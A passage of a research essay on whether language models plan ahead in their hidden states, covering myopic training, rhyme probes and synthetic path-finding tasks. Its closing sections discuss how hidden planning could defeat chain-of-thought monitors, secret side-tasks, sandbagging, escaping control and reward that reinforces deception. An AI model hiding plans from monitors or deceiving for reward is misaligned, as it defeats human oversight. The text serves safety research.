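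Couplets probably make the effect stronger. The poet has already built the line around its rhyme, so earlier words such as "like a starving" make "rabbit" much easier to predict. A model can use these words to achieve a low loss on the rhyme word without learning to write lines that lead up to a rhyme.

However, teacher forcing does not remove the loss on the preparatory words. A model that predicted the noun in advance would still avoid most of the 1.61 loss on "an", and Qwen-3 14B evidently learned to do so. Teacher forcing also does not distinguish synthetic data from natural data, because it causes problems in one synthetic task, star graphs, but plays no part in another, the sine task, where the model never receives an answer as input.

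Hanna and Ameisen expect on-policy reinforcement learning, in which a model continues from its own words and is rewarded for the result, to put more pressure on models to plan. Maar and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models generally score higher on their planning measures, but tuning changes many things at once. A model that writes its own text can also avoid the problem by choosing later words that fit the earlier ones. After writing "a", for example, it can continue with "bookkeeper".

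An experiment in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this adaptation. They had a model continue a human text for 32 tokens, then returned to the human original. The more strictly the model kept to its most probable words, the easier its text was to predict, and the harder it was to predict the first human word that followed. Even random tokens disrupted prediction of the human continuation less than the model's text did. The model's words fit the preceding text but did not prepare for the human text that came next. Reinforcement learning may therefore reward planning mainly when later words cannot be adapted to earlier ones, as when a line must rhyme or a program must pass a test.

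### Small models and simpler gains

Hanna and Ameisen hypothesize that models learn to plan only after they have exhausted simpler ways to reduce their loss. This would explain why the gap grows with size in the Pythia models and why only the larger Qwen-3 models they tested reliably choose "an". They also found that when the correct article is "an", the smallest models rarely have any active planning features. The 4B and 8B models have far fewer when they choose the wrong article than when they choose the right one, and the 14B model has many in both cases.

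Ma and Rui found a similar trend in couplets. They measured how much more accurately a probe predicts the rhyme word from the line break than from the following token. In Gemma-3, this advantage grows from 11 percentage points at 1 billion weights to 38 at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, it is indistinguishable from zero in models of up to 8 billion weights but clearly positive in the largest model of each family.

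Model size cannot be the whole explanation, because a two-layer network pre-caches sines, while the 70-billion-parameter Llama model makes almost no use of the rhyme information at its line break. The small network has no other good way to do its task, whereas Llama can attend directly to the earlier rhyme word. Still, if the hypothesis is right, results from synthetic tasks should apply better to natural language as models grow.

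### Text is not one kind of data

A corpus may include program code, tables and verse as well as prose, and some of these resemble the synthetic tasks. The average myopia gap can be small even if the gap is large in those parts of the corpus. If 5% of tokens had a gap of 1.0 and the rest had a gap of 0.07, the average would be about 0.12, the same as in GPT-2.

A large gap is most likely in code, because Rofin and colleagues found code-related features that act mainly on later tokens, and because multi-token prediction helps more on code than on prose. But code-related features were also common among those that act least on later tokens, probably because code has many short-range rules as well as long-range ones. Any long multiplications in text may be too few for a model to learn from, since Bai and colleagues' models failed after training on 80,800 products.

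Wu and colleagues report the loss for each dataset as a whole. Calculating it separately for code, verse and conversation would require no new training, because they already have the ordinary and myopic Pythia models. This would be the easiest way to find out whether the gap between the models is large for some kinds of text, even though it is small on average.

### Planning without a myopia gap

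The accountant example is not pre-caching, because representing the coming noun at "is" helps predict the next token. Myopic training would therefore reward this representation. Of Hanna and Ameisen's 458 descriptions, 105 require "an", so a model that used only this proportion would give "an" a probability of 0.23. Its loss would be 1.47 when "an" was correct and 0.54 on average over both articles. A model that represents the coming noun at "is" can predict the article almost perfectly, which eliminates nearly all of that 0.54 average loss.

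This saving comes from a diagonal term of the gradient, g(i, i), which myopic descent keeps. A myopic model could therefore learn the representation solely because it helps predict "an". At the next position, attention could reuse it to predict the noun, so cases like this add nothing to the myopia gap.

Yet the representation satisfies both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions for planning, so a small myopia gap does not rule out backward planning. This is an inference from the two definitions, not a published result. The closest published statement is Hanna and Ameisen's remark that Wu and colleagues study representations that do not help predict the next token.

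A myopic model might still fail to learn the plan in practice. To infer the noun at "is", it has to combine what it computed at "handles", "financial" and "records". The features that help predict the next word at each of those positions are probably enough for this, but if the inference also needed features that don't, the plan would depend on pre-caching. Testing this would require myopic training of a fairly large model, because Qwen-3 models with up to 1.7 billion weights always write "a" even with ordinary training.

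The same reasoning applies to rhymes. Halfway through "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", the features for "rabbit" help Claude choose "like", so the next-token loss can train them there. Their origin at the line break is less clear, because they may slightly help predict "His" or may come from circuit sharing or pre-caching. Changing the features shows what they do in the finished model but not which training signal produced them, so the rabbit plan does not refute the breadcrumbs hypothesis.

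The gap could be small even if a rhyme plan came entirely from pre-caching. If one token in 10,000 were a rhyme word, and storing the plan early lowered the loss on that word by 3, the average loss would fall by 0.0003, which is 1/400 of the gap in GPT-2.

Gemma-3-27B may be the best model in which to look for a pre-cached rhyme. Five of its attention heads copy information about the rhyme word to the line break, even though later positions could read that information from the word itself. One could delete these heads' output at the line break and compare the effects on the first word of the next line and on later words, as Rofin and colleagues did for single features. If almost all of the effect were on the later words, pre-caching would be more likely, though circuit sharing would remain possible.

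Success on the sine task is also no evidence that language models plan backward. The task has a very large gap, but a stored sine does not affect any of the outputs leading up to the sum.

### One measure for grammar, graphs and web text

Most studies use either synthetic data or natural text, and their measures differ too much to compare. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, applied the same kind of measure to an artificial grammar, two path-finding tasks and web text. They measured how much a model's hidden states over a prompt reveal about the later states from which it generates words.

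The hidden states over one prompt contain more than 100,000 numbers, so the researchers compressed them. They trained vector-quantized variational autoencoders, networks that replace their input with one code from a fixed list and then approximately reconstruct the input from that code. For the grammar and path-finding tasks, one network reduced all the prompt's hidden states below the last layer to one of 256 codes. Another reduced the last-layer state at each output position to one of 64 codes. Unlike a probe, neither network learns to predict later tokens.

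The researchers then counted how often each pair of codes occurred together and calculated their mutual information:

I(A; B) = the sum of p(a, b) ln[p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))] over all pairs of codes a and b

Mutual information is zero if the two codes are independent. If each code has two equally common values and the codes always match, it is ln 2, or about 0.69. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues divide every value by the highest one in the same experiment, so a score of 1 marks the position about which the prompt's code is most informative, and scores are comparable only within a task. They tested the method on artificial pairs with known mutual information, and it ranked the pairs correctly.

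They trained a separate model for each task, using the architecture of the smallest GPT-3 model. For the grammar and the paths, they trained one version to predict only the next token and another to predict several tokens at once (four for the grammar and two for the paths).

The grammar produces strings of 16 to 67 tokens, and the first 8 to 24 tokens were used as the prompt. Information was highest for the first new token and fell to about a fifth of that level ten tokens later. A model with more than 0.3 billion weights showed the same rapid decline. Multi-token training slowed the decline only slightly.

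In the path-finding tasks, the model read a shuffled list of edges and wrote a path of four or six nodes. The start and goal had the same labels in every graph, so only the nodes in between were hard to predict. The prompt's code was more informative about the second intermediate node than the first on short paths, and it remained comparatively informative about later nodes on long paths. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the models work backward from the goal.

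They also tested whether the prompt's hidden states contain information about correct answers the model does not give. Each graph had two correct paths, which shared only the start and the goal, and at least one decoy that led elsewhere. For graphs the model solved, they divided the information about the unused correct path by the information about a decoy.

| Task and training | Accuracy | Unused path compared with decoy |
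|---|---|---|
| Short paths, next token | 0.92 | 7.60 |
| Short paths, two tokens | 0.88 | 6.29 |
| Long paths, next token | 0.60 | 1.45 |
| Long paths, two tokens | 0.85 | 1.82 |

All the ratios are above 1, so the hidden states contain more information about the unused correct path than about a decoy. This does not show that the model weighed two answers before choosing one, because a search backward from the goal would also find both correct paths and never reach a decoy. The drop from short to long paths is also hard to interpret, because the researchers gave each short path a single code but averaged over separate nodes for long ones.

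The long-path graphs had three long branches, two of them correct, so a model that picked one at random and followed it would be right about 67% of the time. The model trained on the next token had an accuracy of only 0.60, so it may not have learned to choose a branch, the same failure that Bachmann and Nagarajan found. Its ratio of 1.45 suggests that it had some information about which branches reach the goal, but apparently not enough to choose well.

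For web text, the researchers used an eight-layer model and a different comparison. They divided the prompt into blocks of 16 positions and measured how informative each block was, at each layer, about the next few output states. The last block and the last layers were the most informative, and most of the last block's information about the next token came from its final position. This comparison measures how far back the useful information lies rather than how far ahead the model prepares, so web text has no curve to compare with those for grammar and paths.

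Ustaomeroglu and colleagues conclude that the planning horizon depends on the task. That is plausible, but the difference between the grammar and path-finding results could have other causes. One is that in path-finding, they applied the loss only to the answer. The model was not trained to predict the next token at any prompt position before the last, so computation there could prepare for later tokens without competing with next-token prediction. In the grammar task, as in web text, the model was trained to predict the next token at every position. This difference in training could by itself lengthen the horizon in path-finding. Applying the loss to the whole path-finding prompt would test that.

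The tasks also differ in how predictable their outputs are. A grammar allows many continuations, so even a perfect planner's state may reveal little about the tenth token. In the graphs, only two edges touch the goal, so an encoding of those edges would reveal much about the last intermediate node without any search. The researchers acknowledge that this lower uncertainty probably contributes to the results.

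### A direct test of transfer

One could test directly whether the synthetic results hold for natural language by taking ordinary text, adding tokens that require early computation, and varying how common those tokens are. Yuan and colleagues studied a different question, but their design could serve as a model. They replaced 10% of the tokens in web text and put the replacements only in the prediction targets, only in the context, or in both, keeping everything else unchanged.

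Replacements that fit the preceding words did less damage than random ones when the model was trained to predict them, but more when they appeared as context. This pattern held in models of several sizes. With only 3% of tokens replaced, the two differences shrank to 0.03 and 0.01 in loss but kept their direction. Even a small, controlled share of unusual tokens can therefore have a measurable effect on training. Jerpelea's documents with a planted hidden state are another precedent, but their hidden state also helped predict the next word.

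One could test for pre-caching by scattering random numbers through web text and assigning each a secret value from a fixed table. After an occasional marker, the correct next token would be the sum of the last ten secret values. Looking up a value when its number appears does not help predict the next word, but leaving all ten lookups until the marker makes the sum hard to compute. This task has the same structure as the sine task, except that the model also has to predict ordinary English at every position in between.

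Researchers would train ordinary and myopic models of several sizes, with sums making up, for example, 0.1%, 1% or 10% of tokens. They would measure the gap between the two kinds of model separately for sums and ordinary words. The number of sums should stay the same while the amount of surrounding text changes. Otherwise, a failure at 0.1% might mean only that the model saw too few examples.

The explanations lead to different predictions. If low reward prevents pre-caching in text, ordinary models should fail to learn the sums when they make up less than some share of tokens. If small models are still learning simpler ways to improve their predictions, that threshold should fall as models grow. If preparing for later tokens competes with predicting the next word for capacity, predictions of ordinary words near the numbers should get worse as the model learns the sums. To test overlap, a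 second version could make the word after each number depend on the number's secret value. Looking up the value immediately would then help the myopic model predict the next word, so most of the gap should disappear.

Success at a low planted share would show that a transformer can pre-cache while modeling English, but not that pre-caching helps it predict ordinary English. To test that, one would compare the gap on unaltered text with the gap at each planted share, which would give a rough estimate of how much early computation ordinary text requires.

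## What this means for interpreting and monitoring models

### Features that serve another token

Researchers often explain a feature from the passages that activate it and the words it makes more likely to come next. This works for breadcrumbs but can miss features that matter mostly for later tokens, such as Gemma 2 2B's feature for class definitions or the Othello model's representation of squares that do not affect the next move. If deleting a feature leaves the next token unchanged, the feature may still help predict a later token, or it may be a useless by-product of circuit sharing.

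Feature circuits, the diagrams Hanna and Ameisen use to trace how features activate one another, have a similar limitation. Such a diagram starts from a chosen output and includes only what contributed to it, so a circuit for the next token leaves out pre-cached features. To find them, the analyst has to start from a later token, as the Anthropic researchers did with "rabbit". The method also treats the attention pattern as fixed. A pre-cached feature can affect later positions only through attention, and if it does so by changing where those positions attend, the circuit omits that effect.

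### Telling the explanations apart

Suppose the first line of a couplet ends in "fright", the model ends the second line with "night", and a probe can decode "night" from the hidden state at the line break. The decoded "night" could be a breadcrumb, a pre-cached feature or a backward plan. We can't tell which from the probe alone, but we can by answering four further questions.

| Question | Breadcrumb | Pre-cached feature | Backward plan |
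|---|---|---|---|
| Does it help predict the first word of the line? | Yes | No | Either |
| Does it cause the line to end in "night"? | Possibly | Yes | Yes |
| Does it make the words in between fit "night"? | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Did training on later words produce it? | No | Yes | Either |

To answer the first question, the analyst deletes the "night" feature at the line break, leaves "fright" in place, and measures the change in the next prediction. To answer the second, the analyst makes the same deletion, supplies the first few words of the line, as Ma and Rui did, and lets the model write the rest. Supplying the entire line would be a mistake because a phrase such as "in the" already makes "night" likely.

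Answering the third question requires the regeneration test, which compares lines written with and without the feature. Answering the fourth requires myopic training, in which a second model is trained without the signal from later losses, so this question usually cannot be answered for a finished commercial model. If the feature does not help with the first word but still appears after myopic training, it probably comes from circuit sharing.

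The last column contains "either" twice because a backward plan is defined by what a representation does, not by why it exists.

A causal claim should also specify the position and layer. For example, the claim that Gemma-3-27B stores its rhyme at the line break is true only from about layer 30 onward. Qwen3-32B hardly uses the rhyme information at its line break. A probe there might still be good enough to warn of a coming word, but preventing the word requires intervening where the model uses the information.

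### Why overseers read written reasoning

Hidden planning matters for safety because developers oversee many AI systems by reading what the systems write before acting. Reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to write out a chain of thought, working through a problem before they answer. A second AI system can read this text and flag signs of harmful intent. But if a model can work out a harmful plan in its hidden states, the text may look harmless.

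*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why a model might reveal its reasoning. The model may tend to write its reasoning down, which is useful but unreliable, or it may be unable to do the task otherwise. The second reason follows from the architecture, because a standard transformer must use the text to carry out any chain of dependent steps that is too long for its layers to complete in one pass.

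*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) measures this limit as opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation between two points that people can interpret, such as written tokens. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) explains that this depth is proportional to the number of layers in a standard transformer. Filler tokens do not increase it.

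Models trained only on answers have so far learned to search much less deeply than their layers allow. Xu and colleagues found a limit of three to seven steps in their experiments. Most open models also do little to prepare a line of verse for its rhyme. Both results suggest that a model would have to write down any complex plan. A test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) supports this more directly. OpenAI told Astra to secretly solve mathematics problems that normally take it 1,000 to 32,000 tokens while doing a programming task. A monitor that could see both the reasoning and the actions always noticed this.

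These findings are less reassuring for plans that need little search. A model that has read many descriptions of a fraud may be able to recall a plan for one instead of working it out. The depth limits do not apply to knowledge stored in the weights. Korbak and colleagues point out that some dangerous actions may require little reasoning, and that a model can write down harmless reasoning while leaving out the part that matters.

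The weak results on couplets may not last either. Hanna and Ameisen found that forward and backward planning improve with model size, although forward planning develops faster. They expect reinforcement learning to encourage planning further. There is little direct evidence for this, but OpenAI reports that Astra got better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning during reinforcement learning, and that this change correlated with better performance without written reasoning.

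### How much models can do without writing

Redwood Research estimates that GPT-5.5 has a time horizon of three minutes, meaning that it succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person three minutes. The 95% interval runs from less than one minute to about an hour. Redwood Research's median forecast was that models could pass seven minutes by 2028, and it expected about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

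GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, seems to have reached that level already. The UK government's AI Security Institute measured its horizon at 30.9 minutes on competition mathematics, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, but warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* uses Redwood Research's broader set of tests and estimates the horizon at 8 minutes to 1 hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes.

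That estimate depends heavily on how one treats the tests that Astra has nearly solved, as the results for tasks with short answers show:

| Tests included | Estimated horizon |
|---|---|
| All 31 | 2.5 hours |
| All 31, plus ten imaginary tests with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, assuming Astra fails every task | 19 minutes |
| Only tests that Astra has not nearly solved | 9 minutes |

The imaginary tests reasonably correct for a lack of long tasks, but they largely determine the answer. The raw scores are stronger evidence of progress. Astra solves 77% of one set of competition mathematics problems without written reasoning, while GPT-5.5 solves 39%. Counting to 500 as filler adds another 12 percentage points to Astra's score, so a test without fillers can underestimate the model's ability.

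A horizon of 30 minutes also does not mean that Astra can solve every problem a person could think through in 30 minutes. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, an informal study, asks which element's atomic number equals the number of letters in the surname of the inventor after whom Belgrade's airport is named. Astra always answered correctly. Accuracy fell to 70% when the question described Belgrade as the capital furthest down the Danube, and to 20% when it also described the Danube as the longest river through Albert Einstein's birthplace, although a person who knows the facts could probably answer that version in under two minutes.

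The study puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five such steps, compared with two or three for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the prompt contains the facts in tables, Astra can chain ten lookups without error. For monitoring, the number of dependent steps a harmful plan requires is therefore more informative than a time in minutes. Nobody has measured that number. The study's guess is that deliberately doing badly on a test takes at most three steps if the model doesn't try hard to avoid detection, and that escaping a developer's control takes many.

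The cause of Astra's improvement is disputed. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes concern over "recurrent depth", a design in which a model runs layers repeatedly before it writes a token. Later layers can then pass information back to earlier ones without any text, which Korbak and colleagues assume in their argument cannot happen. The multi-hop study suggests that looping may help by giving the model several chances to retrieve a fact, even if it less than doubles the model's total depth.

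Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told critics that monitoring could become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), he gives three such reasons: models can do more without written reasoning, they are better at manipulating their reasoning, and that reasoning is increasingly mixed with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise. But Inc. Russia reports that a later OpenAI study lists architecture as a cause, along with greater capability, training methods and the wish to save computation, so architecture probably explains at least part of the change.

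Astra writes shorter and less informative reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol, and more often writes none. In OpenAI's tests, a monitor that read only this reasoning was worse at inferring what Astra had done than what Sol had done, though most of the difference disappeared when both models reasoned at length. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the next version is even harder to monitor this way in some tests. Monitors that also see the model's actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

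Developers therefore can't assume that a model must write out its reasoning to do a dangerous task. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) calls for testing which dangerous capabilities a model has without written reasoning. These tests should include filler tokens and repeated prompts.

Pachocki proposes monitors that read hidden states. The filler experiments suggest that these monitors should cover easy tokens as well as the position just before an action, because DeepSeek V3 held intermediate results at the filler dots. The monitors would also need to distinguish plans from other information in the hidden states, since a model reading about fraud will represent fraud without planning to commit it.

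### Myopic training as a safety measure

Wu and colleagues suggest that myopic models, which are trained without the signal from later losses, might be safer or easier to interpret because every computation would serve the next token. They did not test this, and the claim is too strong, since circuit sharing can still put features where they have no use. But myopic training might prevent some hidden computation at easy tokens. In the multiplication experiment, for example, the myopic model could not take advantage of the extra zeros.

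For GPT-2, the measured gap of 0.12 corresponds to about 13% higher perplexity. The gap would probably be larger for current models, and larger still on tasks such as long multiplication. A developer would have to accept a less capable model in return for a benefit nobody has yet demonstrated.

Wu and colleagues also suggest switching to a locally myopic model for especially important tokens or near the end of a text, where preparing for later tokens matters less. This could improve the next prediction with little harm to later ones. It would not remove hidden preparation, because the locally myopic model uses earlier hidden states from an ordinary model.

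In AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, "myopic" often describes an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its current action. Such an agent has no reason to deceive its overseers today to gain influence next month. Myopic training in Wu and colleagues' sense does not produce this property, because it limits which losses can change a hidden state, not what the model's words are meant to achieve.

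A model can have either kind of myopia without the other. The small network that stores sines prepares for later tokens but has no aims in the world. A myopic model that predicts the next word of a fraudster's email may need to represent what the fraudster wants, just as it may need to represent "accountant" to choose "an". Such a model can also write a plan into its output and follow it later, because blocking gradients through hidden states does not stop it from reading its own text.

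In its simplest form, reinforcement learning raises the probability of every token in a response that earned a high reward. If an agent gets a reward for completing a sale, training can reinforce a false statement near the start of the conversation because the sale went through. Blocking the training signal through earlier hidden states would not prevent this, because the reward for the sale applies directly to the tokens in the false statement. To make an agent myopic about consequences, developers would have to change what they reward, for example by judging each step without regard to what follows from it.
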